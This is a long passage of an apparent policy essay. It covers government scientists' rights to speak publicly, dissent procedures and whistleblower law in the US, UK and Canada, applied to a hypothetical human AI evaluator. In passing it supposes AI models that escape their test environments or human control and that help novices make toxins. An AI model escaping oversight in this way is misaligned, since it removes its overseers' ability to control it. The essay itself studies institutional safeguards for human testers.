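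NASA's press office had distorted publicity about climate science, but the investigators found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had ordered this, or that NASA had interfered with the research itself. Scientists kept publishing in journals, where anyone could still read their findings. Hansen gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, and his laboratory's spending had risen since 2003.

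In March 2006 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, issued a new policy that let press officers edit a release for style but not change its scientific data. Scientists could tell journalists their professional conclusions and appeal edits they disagreed with. They were to give notice of interviews where possible and had to label personal views that went beyond their expertise. The investigators had heard of no complaints under the policy by the end of 2007.

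Going public therefore helped Hansen and his colleagues. But NASA's leaders said they had learned how bad the dispute was from the press and Congress, because no scientist had made a formal internal complaint. NASA had no proper procedure for settling such disputes, so it's hard to know whether a private complaint would have worked as well. Hansen was also unusually famous, and a junior colleague might not have had the support of the *New York Times*. Hansen stayed at NASA until 2013, even after police had arrested him at environmental protests, and then retired to campaign.

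### Canada's media rules

In November 2007, under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, Canada's environment department began requiring communications staff to coordinate every interview with its scientists. Other departments copied the rule, which applied well beyond climate policy. One geoscientist could not give interviews about a flood that happened 13,000 years ago.

That example comes from *The Big Chill* (2013), a report by PIPSC, the union that represents most Canadian federal scientists. In June 2013 a polling company invited 15,398 of the union's members to take an online survey, and 4,069 did.

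| What the scientists reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% |
| They could not share concerns about a harmful departmental decision without fear of retaliation | 86% |
| They knew of cases where political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment | 50% |
| Managers or press staff had stopped them answering a question in the past five years | 37% |
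| Someone had often or sometimes asked them to omit or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |

The union wanted stronger protection for its members, and scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to answer the survey. Research Money's *Majority of federal scientists say they are not allowed to speak freely* gives the response rate as 26 per cent. Even if every scientist who didn't respond felt free to speak, the about 3,660 who said they were not would still be nearly a quarter of everyone invited.

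The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of severe restrictions, because the question asked whether scientists could speak "freely and without constraints", and someone who only had to notify a press officer could truthfully answer no. The half of scientists who knew of scandals may have known of the same few. The 37 per cent figure is more useful because those scientists were reporting something that had happened to them.

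When Justin Trudeau's Liberal government took office in November 2015, it told scientists they could speak again. The union wanted a protection that the next government could not withdraw with a memo, so in December 2016 it negotiated a contract clause. The clause gave scientists the right to talk about science and their own research without being official spokespeople, as long as they followed the public service's ethics code. When the union repeated its survey in 2017, the share of scientists who felt unable to speak freely had fallen from 90 per cent to 53 per cent. Many were still cautious, even though the government was encouraging them to talk.

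An AI tester with the same clause in her contract could explain how a model performed, but the clause would give her much less protection if she called for a slowdown.

### David Nutt and the line between advising and campaigning

British ministers tried to draw that line in a dispute about drugs. David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, chaired the council that advises the government on illegal drugs. In a 2009 lecture he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised ministers for putting cannabis in a stricter legal category against the council's advice. When a research centre published the lecture that October, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign. Johnson explained that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

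Johnson had a point, since ministers may find it hard to confide in an adviser who attacks their decisions. But Nutt was an unpaid outside expert giving an academic lecture, and his ranking of drugs was part of his research. If repeating published advice after ministers reject it counts as campaigning, ministers can silence an adviser by rejecting his advice.

Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks. In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with independent scientific advisers. The principles protect advisers' freedom to publish and discuss their research, but advisers are expected to respect ministers' right to decide and to make clear in what capacity they are speaking. A professor who advises UK AISI part-time could rely on these principles, but a career official there could not, because the Civil Service Code still governs what she says.

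### The promise of scientific integrity

American agencies wrote scientific-integrity policies after a 2009 instruction from President Obama, and President Biden strengthened them from 2021. The policies generally barred officials from altering findings for political reasons, let scientists discuss their research with journalists, and named someone to investigate complaints. In *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023), a Union of Concerned Scientists survey, scientists at six agencies reported better morale and working conditions than under previous administrations. The group had campaigned for such policies, so it had reason to welcome this result.

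Rules of this kind work better against managers who cut a scientist's sentences than against self-censorship. Scientific American's *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves* describes a 2018 survey, also by the Union of Concerned Scientists, in which federal scientists reported leaving out climate work without being ordered to.

The policies also depended on the president. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that required agencies to undo the Biden-era changes and return to the rules of January 2021 until they had written new ones. Each agency's head had to choose a senior appointee to handle alleged violations. The order was still in force at the start of 2026, so a scientist who accuses political leaders of distorting her work may have to complain to someone those leaders chose.

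Much of the order sets standards that any good AI tester should want, such as reproducible results and honesty about uncertainty. But it also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely" and overly cautious scenarios unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. If an evaluator reports a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, an appointee might consider it too unlikely to mention.

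### The open letters of 2025

Between June and August 2025, employees at several agencies published open letters criticising the administration. In June, nearly 500 staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, signed the Bethesda Declaration, according to R&D World. They modelled it on Jay Bhattacharya's 2020 declaration against Covid lockdowns. Bhattacharya had since become NIH director. "He is proud of his statement, and we are proud of ours," one signer said, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

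On 30 June about 270 current and former employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a "Declaration of Dissent", according to the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026). They wrote that they were acting in their personal capacity, though the letter listed some of their job titles.

The head of the EPA's ethics office found no breach of the Hatch Act and no misuse of position, according to emails quoted in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’* (Bogardus, 2026). On 2 July, an employment lawyer at the agency advised that the First Amendment probably protected the letter and that punishing its signers would carry "significant legal risk" (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning*).

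The next day the agency put about 140 signers on leave. It later charged staff with "conduct unbecoming of a federal employee". Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, complained that they had used their official titles and spread misinformation. The agency has since dismissed the lawyer's email as preliminary advice that did not concern any particular employee. *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters* (Borst, 2026) reports that Zeldin told Congress in April 2026 that he had followed legal advice. That could be true if other lawyers disagreed with the one whose email became public.

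Estimates of the punishments differ. The main union counted 15 dismissals and more than 50 two-week unpaid suspensions. The senators counted 20 dismissals and said that the agency suspended everyone else it had put on leave.

Other agencies treated their letter-writers very differently. The comparison below comes mostly from a May 2026 press release on the news site YubaNet by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which helps represent some of the dismissed EPA staff.

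| Agency | What happened to the signers |
|---|---|
| EPA | About 140 put on leave, 15 to 20 dismissed, many others suspended |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | More than a dozen on paid leave for eight months, then reinstated |
| NIH | No action against most; one on paid leave for about six months, then reinstated |
| NASA | No discipline |
| National Science Foundation | No discipline |

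These employees all worked for the same president under the same Constitution, so an official thinking of signing such a letter could not have predicted from the law alone what would happen to her. The outcome seems to have depended more on her agency's leaders.

The courts have not settled whether the EPA acted lawfully. Six dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025, and their case was still pending in April 2026. In July 2026, seven former employees sued for reinstatement. They say the agency picked them for dismissal because they had fewer job protections (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). A union sued in September, alleging that the agency had ended its collective bargaining rights partly to make it easier to discipline signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract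 termination*). None of these cases had produced a reported ruling on free speech by that month.

The letters drew attention but seem to have changed little. Bhattacharya met some of the NIH signers in July 2025. A year after the declaration, they complained in 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2026) that he had "largely ignored" their concerns. By then, NIH had lost more than 4,400 staff since the start of 2025, about a fifth of its workforce, according to Government Executive (2026).

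Hansen had more success than the 2025 signers, probably because he was complaining about something that NASA's leaders did not want to defend. Griffin could side with him and blame the press office. The signers were attacking policies that their leaders had chosen and were proud of, and publicity gives such leaders much less reason to back down.

### Experiments on advocacy and trust

A warning may affect how people see the scientist even when it doesn't change policy. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. In the mildest, he reported a finding. In the others, he described the risks, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, urged action without naming a policy, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants, or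 called for more nuclear power stations.

Readers found the scientist about equally credible in every version except the one about nuclear power, where his credibility fell. None of the statements measurably changed their trust in climate scientists as a group. Calling for limits on coal plants didn't noticeably hurt his credibility, even though that issue also divided the parties, so a controversial demand doesn't always damage a scientist. But only about 200 people read each statement, and a study of that size could easily miss a small loss of trust.

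Endorsing a candidate appears to be more harmful. Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, ran a preregistered experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, some of whom learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

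Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found a similar pattern in *Politicized Scientists*. They showed a representative sample of Americans made-up profiles of academics whose social media posts differed politically. Participants rated neutral academics the most credible. The more strongly an academic's posts favoured either side, the less credible they seemed, especially to readers on the other side.

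People are more favourable to advocacy when researchers simply ask them about it. For *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society*, Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries. Fifty-two per cent thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23 per cent opposed scientists advocating particular policies. People may support outspoken scientists in general but object to one they disagree with.

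These findings suggest that a donation to a political committee could do the AI evaluator more damage than her post, if people heard about it. But she needs the trust of particular leaders more than the average person's. If the president opposes slowing AI down, his advisers may react to her post much as Trump supporters reacted to *Nature*'s endorsement. None of these studies tested a government official, though it would be fairly easy to show political staff from both parties the same test result and vary whether the tester had publicly called for a slowdown.

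### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate scientists had much better evidence than AI evaluators have. They have measured carbon dioxide continuously in Hawaii since 1958, and separate teams calculate the world's temperature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reviewed the research since 1988, with governments approving its summaries line by line. People can also check old forecasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after adjustment for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate.

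Nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe in this way. Model evaluation is only a few years old, and companies often replace a model within months of a test. The *International AI Safety Report* begins a consensus process, but its first full edition came out only in 2025. An evaluator who warns of human extinction has to rely far more on her own judgment than Hansen did when he warned about sea levels, because he could point to a large body of physics that his critics had failed to overturn.

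Hansen's critics could also look up his data. While NASA's press office held back a press release, a journal published the underlying paper. The US centre has paused publishing, so its evaluators can't share their findings this way, and some results would be dangerous to publish anyway. If an evaluator says that a secret test frightened her, the public can't tell whether she is reporting the test's results or her own opinions. Her advocacy may therefore reduce public trust in her more than the climate experiments suggest.

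Hansen didn't need an oil company's permission to measure the temperature, but the US centre tests AI models under voluntary agreements. If an official's warning makes a developer feel attacked, the developer could stop cooperating, and the government might then know less about the danger.

AI evaluators have an advantage over climate scientists because they can repeat a test. A second team with access to the same model could check an alarming result within weeks, whereas nobody can rerun the twentieth century with lower emissions. Evaluators therefore have less need to wait decades for a consensus, and one who fears catastrophe by 2030 would not wait that long.

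NASA's 2006 rule that editing must not change scientific data transfers well to AI. It works as well for a classified report as for a press release, provided that the evaluator can appeal to someone outside the chain of command that changed the data. Canada's experience suggests that employers should put this right in a contract and that staff will take years to trust it.

The inspector general's staff thought listeners would naturally connect Hansen's views with his work at NASA, even though he had told them not to. An evaluator who posts that AI could kill everyone should expect readers to connect the post with her work too, even if she leaves out her job title. She should also expect a complaint about an altered result to get further than a demand for a slowdown, because leaders can correct a report and blame a subordinate, whereas a slowdown would mean giving up a policy they chose.

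## Dissent and the duty to carry out policies officials oppose

NASA had no proper procedure for settling Hansen's dispute with its press office. Some agencies do give staff a formal way to object, and both countries have laws that protect certain warnings. An AI evaluator can use these procedures and laws to be heard, but they rarely let her stop a policy.

### When an official may refuse

American employment tribunals generally expect a federal employee to obey an order first and challenge it afterwards. The main exception is for unlawful orders. Federal law forbids agencies to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require her to break a law, and in 2017 Congress extended this protection to orders that would require her to break a rule or regulation. In *Stifling Dissent*, a study for the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) read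 the protection as covering anyone who reasonably believes an order is unlawful. The statute's wording is narrower, so an official who refuses an order because she has misread the law risks punishment.

British officials must also comply with the law, and they may not frustrate a lawful policy by failing to act on it. If an official has complained and still feels unable to carry out an instruction, the Civil Service Code requires her to resign.

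If the evaluator's director told her to assure legislators that a model had passed a test it failed, she could refuse in either country, because complying would help deceive them. If he told her to stop testing whether models can escape human control, she would probably have to stop, because her belief that the instruction is dangerous doesn't make it unlawful.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

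The oldest American dissent procedure dates from the Vietnam War. In April 1970 about 250 State Department employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia. President Nixon's impulse was to fire them, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, but the department resisted and formally created the Dissent Channel two years later. The first instructions, from November 1971, emphasised that dissent should stay "in-house", at least to begin with, according to the association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

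American citizens whom the State Department employs directly can use its Dissent Channel to send a message about foreign policy to the secretary of state's planning staff, who should generally reply within 60 days. The department forbids retaliation, but the reply doesn't have to address the argument, and the sender can't appeal. The sender must also keep defending the policy in public. The department tells employees who can't do this that their options include resigning.

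In January 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban, which barred people from several mostly Muslim countries. The message leaked, and the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers should "either get with the program or they can go." Bethany Milton, the main author, told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her, but believed a colleague had suffered and quietly retired. Courts soon blocked the ban and the administration replaced it, but there is no good evidence that the message contributed to either.

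Most messages get much less attention. The channel has carried about five to ten a year for most of its history. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports an average of almost nine a year and a record of 33 in 1977. The 1977 total was high partly because one labour officer, Arthur Purcell, used the channel repeatedly.

It is hard to find a dissent message that clearly changed a policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, heard long afterwards that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Elzar Camper's 2017 message on visa security had somewhat more effect, since his bureau's leaders used some of his recommendations in meetings with the National Security Council staff. The Foreign Service Journal argues that strong dissents have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Even if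 that is true, influence that takes years would do little to reassure an evaluator who expects a catastrophe by 2030.

The ban on retaliation has not always worked. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Purcell, but the ambassador kept his post for three more years. In the 1990s the inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had punished two subordinates for using the channel, and she received a reprimand. Investigators did not substantiate the formal complaints made in 2014 and 2015. The department doesn't publish figures on the channel, so outsiders can't tell how often its users face retaliation.

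### How the nuclear regulator settles technical disputes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, created a more demanding procedure in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Employees can use it to contest an established technical, legal or policy position. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes one case in which staff objected when the agency agreed to let a reactor run for weeks with one of its emergency generators out of action.

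The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the steps, with targets in business days:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, she submits a form explaining the agency's position, her own, and what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt hers.
2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 days and may spend another 10 looking for a quick agreement.
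3. The agency appoints a panel within 10 days. It normally has three members, including one from a list the employee provides. None of them should have authority over her.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, investigates, and reports within 75 days. It should ignore her qualifications and possible motives.
5. A senior manager decides within 30 days and may reject the panel's conclusions.
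6. The employee has 15 days to appeal, usually to the agency's top career official, who aims to finish within 77 days.

This would suit a dispute over whether an AI model gave novices "useful help" with a toxin. The rule about motives would especially help an evaluator from the AI safety community, because the panel would have to consider her evidence rather than who her friends are. A testing body could also borrow a panel member from another government's laboratory. One weakness is that the senior manager who decides usually runs the office whose position is in dispute.

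The employee must still carry out tasks that follow from the final decision, even if she disagrees with it. She can ask the agency to publish the case file, but managers decide whether to do so.

Until recently, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) procedure for reviewing staff dissent would have been too slow for disputes about AI. The targets for the first decision added up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and a company might have replaced the disputed model by then. In March 2026 the NRC cut this target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each dispute by its importance to safety, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. The agency had already tried the new approach on two disputes over draft decisions, which took an average of 7.5 days. Two cases are too few to show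 whether the quicker reviews are as thorough as the old ones.

The procedure has sometimes changed the agency's work. In 2019 the NRC rejected an employee's objection to how it handled a new type of reactor fuel, and he appealed. The agency clarified its policies, and its top career official thanked him for changes that would protect public safety.

Users still report paying a price. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach collected the agency's own survey results:

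| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Users of the procedure, 2016 | 100% of respondents reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings |
| Users of a related procedure for draft decisions, 2013 | 75% of respondents said it had led to a worse performance rating |
| All staff, 2015 | 20% did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation |

Only about three people a year used the main procedure between 2010 and 2018, so the 100 per cent figure must come from a small group. Some of them may also have blamed the procedure for setbacks that had other causes. But colleagues will notice if nearly everyone who objects believes that objecting hurt their career, whether or not they are right.

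How well a dissent procedure works also depends on who runs the agency. *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that President Trump had fired a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and required the White House to review all the commission's draft rules. A panel may still reach an honest conclusion under those conditions, but senior managers may be less willing to accept it.

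Neither the US centre nor UK AISI appears to have published its own dissent procedure, though either may have an internal one. Their staff can use the general complaint routes open to other officials in their departments. Writing down a dedicated procedure would take little effort and would give a worried tester something to try before contacting a journalist.

### What American whistleblower law protects

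An evaluator without a dissent channel may have to rely on whistleblower law. It protects federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Disagreement with a lawful policy isn't protected unless it also reveals one of these. The Office of Special Counsel told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that it was "untested" whether the law protects someone simply for using a dissent channel.

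The leading case on disclosing danger to public safety is about Teresa Chambers, who became chief of the US Park Police in 2002. In December 2003 *The Washington Post* published an interview in which she warned that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The government removed her in July 2004, according to Federal Legal Corner's *Disclosing Danger to Public Safety*.

The Merit Systems Protection Board at first treated her warning as a policy disagreement, which it reasoned could be protected only if the policy was "not debatable among reasonable people". *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010) recounts that the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's rulings, decided in 2008 that this was the wrong test for a warning about danger. The court said the board should instead consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be. In January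 2011 the board ordered the government to reinstate her, six and a half years after her removal.

This helps the evaluator, because reasonable people disagree about almost every AI policy. But the three factors would treat her possible warnings very differently.

| Warning | Likelihood | Timing | Harm | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model guided six out of ten novices through making a toxin, and the company will release it on Friday | Supported by a test | Days | Many deaths | Protected |
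| This model sometimes escapes its test environment, and a stronger one is due next year | Uncertain | A year | Unclear | Could go either way |
| AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing most people this century | Low and disputed | Possibly decades | Extreme | Probably not protected |
| The government is wrong to build AI faster | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Policy disagreement |

The evaluator may care most about the 5 per cent forecast, but it would probably get the least protection of the three warnings about danger. Courts are wary of claims of harm that depends on speculative conditions or lies far in the future, however terrible the harm. If she believes the danger will arrive within two years, she should give her evidence for that timing. A specific test result would help her more than another survey of experts.

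The law generally protects a federal employee's disclosure to the public only if no statute specifically forbids it and the information isn't classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency regulation forbidding disclosure was not enough to remove protection from Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off some flights. An evaluator who published a company's trade secrets would have a weaker case, because a criminal statute forbids federal employees to disclose them. She could take classified results to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel.

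She may also give unclassified information to Congress, where some members already want to know why the US centre stopped publishing its reports.

### Who would hear her complaint

These rights depend on the bodies that enforce them. The Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals from January 2017 until March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. It lost its quorum again in April 2025, after President Trump dismissed one of its members, and regained it that October. In December 2025 an appeals court held that the president could dismiss board members without showing cause. The people deciding the evaluator's case might therefore depend for their jobs on the leaders she had accused.

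Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in the same way early in 2025. He had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice of the inspectors general's removal, but did not reinstate them.

A complaint may still succeed, but an official deciding whether to speak should expect a long wait and should not count on getting her job back. If the government has moved her into Schedule Policy/Career, she must rely on her own agency to enforce the ban on retaliation.

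### How British officials can object

A British evaluator can complain if someone asks her to break the Civil Service Code. She would normally start with her manager or a designated officer in her department, and can then go to the Civil Service Commission. Since 2006 officials have also been able to complain directly to the Commission, according to *Civil Service Ethics*, an unofficial guide. The Commission can investigate and recommend a remedy, but it can't order ministers to change a policy.

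The Code helps most in disputes about honesty and evidence. If the evaluator's director removed the finding about six novices from a briefing for ministers, she could complain under the Code that he was hiding an inconvenient fact. She would have no such complaint if ministers read the finding and accepted the risk, even if she thought they were being reckless.

Permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, have a stronger tool because they answer to Parliament for spending. A permanent secretary should ask for a written ministerial direction before going ahead with a proposal that fails one of four tests:

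- regularity, meaning that the spending is within the department's legal powers and budget;
- propriety, meaning that it meets Parliament's standards for handling public money;
- value for money;
- feasibility, meaning that the department can carry out the plan properly and on time.

When a department's top official asks for a direction, the minister can order the department to proceed and takes responsibility for the decision. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, who ran the Home Office, asked for a direction on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda because he could not be sure the policy would be good value for money. Priti Patel, the home secretary, gave it, and the policy went ahead. The department published both letters, which made his doubts and her decision public.

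Danger to the public isn't one of the four grounds for seeking a direction. A permanent secretary might ask for one before spending £50 million on an AI system that had failed its tests, since it might not work. An order to stop testing for loss of control would save money, so it might not require a direction. The evaluator cannot demand a direction, but a clear memo from her might persuade the permanent secretary to ask for one.

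Britain's whistleblower law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, covers information that a worker reasonably believes shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or a cover-up of any of these. The worker must also reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the Act to mean more probable than not. That would be a serious problem for someone warning of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, though she might argue that a model already on sale is endangering people now, as a faulty brake endangers a driver before any crash.

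A civil servant qualifies for the Act's protection most easily if she tells her employer or an official regulator. If she goes to a journalist, she must meet further conditions, and she loses protection if the disclosure is a crime, for instance under the Official Secrets Act. But going to the media can be lawful. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, told the BBC about failures in the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. She lost her security clearance and then her job, and in 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that her dismissal was unfair.

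### Rwanda, Gaza and the meaning of the law

British officials must obey the law, but until 2024 it was unclear what they should do when ministers chose to break a treaty. The Conservative government told Home Office staff to remove an asylum seeker to Rwanda if a minister approved it, even if the European Court of Human Rights had ordered a delay. The FDA, the senior officials' union, argued that this would force its members to break the Civil Service Code.

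The High Court ruled for the government. The court accepted that the duty to comply with the law normally includes Britain's international obligations. But domestic law allowed ministers to decide to breach the treaty, so officials had to carry out the decision. Labour abandoned the policy after winning the 2024 election, and no higher court considered the point.

Domestic law can protect an official who defies a minister. In 2022 Edwin Poots, Northern Ireland's agriculture minister, ordered officials to stop building border posts that Britain's agreement with the European Union required. His permanent secretary told a committee that he was acting against the minister's wishes because he had to comply with the law, and a judge suspended the minister's order.

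An evaluator could therefore refuse to ignore a British statute that required safety tests. If Britain had only promised the tests in a treaty, and Parliament let ministers disregard that treaty, she would probably have to follow the ministers' instructions.

The Foreign Office faced a similar dispute over Gaza. In May 2025 more than 300 of its staff wrote to the foreign secretary, David Lammy, questioning arms sales to Israel and asking whether Britain was complicit in breaches of international law. The department's two most senior officials replied that staff who profoundly disagreed with policy could resign, which they called "an honourable course".

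The reply was a fair summary of the Code's position on policy, but the signers had also raised a legal question. An official who asks whether an instruction is legal deserves an answer from a lawyer before anyone suggests that she leave. If UK AISI responded to a technical warning by suggesting that the official leave, it might lose the person who understood the problem without finding out whether she was right.

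### Advice, a leak and a delay

Three of the evaluator's five possible acts are ways of dissenting at work: writing advice against a policy, releasing a withheld test result, and delaying an instruction.

| Act | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice against a policy | Lawful, but protected against retaliation only if it reveals a specific danger or wrongdoing | Part of her job under the Code |
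| Releasing a withheld result | May be protected if it reveals a specific danger and no statute or classification forbids it | Breaches the Code, though whistleblower law may protect her |
| Secretly delaying an instruction | Not protected if the instruction is lawful | Breaches the Code |

Keeping the test result separate from her policy advice also gives her memo more legal protection in the United States. If she argues only that the whole AI programme is reckless, the law would probably treat the memo as policy disagreement, even if she is correct.

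A withheld research result is the hardest case because the official may not know why her leaders are holding it back. Before releasing it, she could ask for the reason in writing and then go to an inspector general, Congress or, in Britain, the Civil Service Commission. A 2012 American law protects employees who reveal the suppression of research, but only if they reasonably believe the suppression involves wrongdoing or danger of a kind whistleblower law already covers.

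She has no good legal defence for the secret delay in either country. She could get much of the same benefit openly by telling her director that she needs three weeks to repeat a test and explaining what could go wrong if he refuses. He may still refuse, but he would then know the risks. An agency could go further and let a review panel suspend a disputed instruction for two weeks when an employee presents new evidence. The NRC's check for repeated complaints would help stop anyone from using such a rule to stall indefinitely.

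### Do extreme stakes justify disobedience?

An official who fears human extinction may find all these rules trivial. Suppose she thinks that carrying out an instruction at once, instead of three weeks late, adds one chance in 100,000 that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive. By her estimate, obeying promptly causes an average of 80,000 deaths, which may seem to her far worse than breaking a rule against delay.

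Her colleague who fears delay can make the same kind of calculation. About 60 million people die each year. If he thinks there is a one in 20 chance that advanced AI will soon halve that number, a three-week delay would mean about 87,000 additional deaths on average. He could use this figure to justify hiding her test results. Neither of them can show that their probability is right, and a small change in either probability would reverse the comparison.

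She could reply that extinction is permanent, while a delay is temporary. That difference is a good reason for leaders to be more careful about extinction. But the deaths that occur during the delay are permanent too, and the colleague may believe that losing a race with China would also be irreversible. A government can't permit only the officials with correct beliefs to disobey, because officials on each side think their own beliefs are correct.

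Even if everyone were equally sincere and careful, individual disobedience would produce too many mistakes. Suppose 20 testers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that an order is dangerous enough to sabotage. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". If each tester first had to persuade two out of three equally fallible colleagues, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. In practice it would fall less, because people in one small field tend to make the same mistakes. This is a good reason to choose some reviewers from outside the field.

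Disobedience has occasionally been right. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a computer warning of five incoming American missiles as a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide, and he had a specific reason to doubt the warning, because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

The evaluator's secret delay is very different from Petrov's case. If she has three weeks to stall, she also has time to warn her director, an inspector general and several members of Congress. Her case would be more like his if a model were escaping in front of her and her boss told her to leave it connected. Few people would blame her for disconnecting it, and she could report what she had done a minute later.

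Officials should have much more freedom to warn about a policy than to obstruct it, because leaders can answer an open warning but may never notice a secret delay.

This rule is hardest to accept when the evaluator has tried every lawful route and nobody has listened. The record of the dissent channels suggests this could easily happen. She can still refuse openly, or resign and explain why within the limits of secrecy law. Her leaders may then give the job to someone else, and if she was right about the danger, obeying the rule could prove a terrible mistake. But if leaders have learned that frightened officials secretly sabotage decisions they dislike, she can't expect them to trust the next one's test results.
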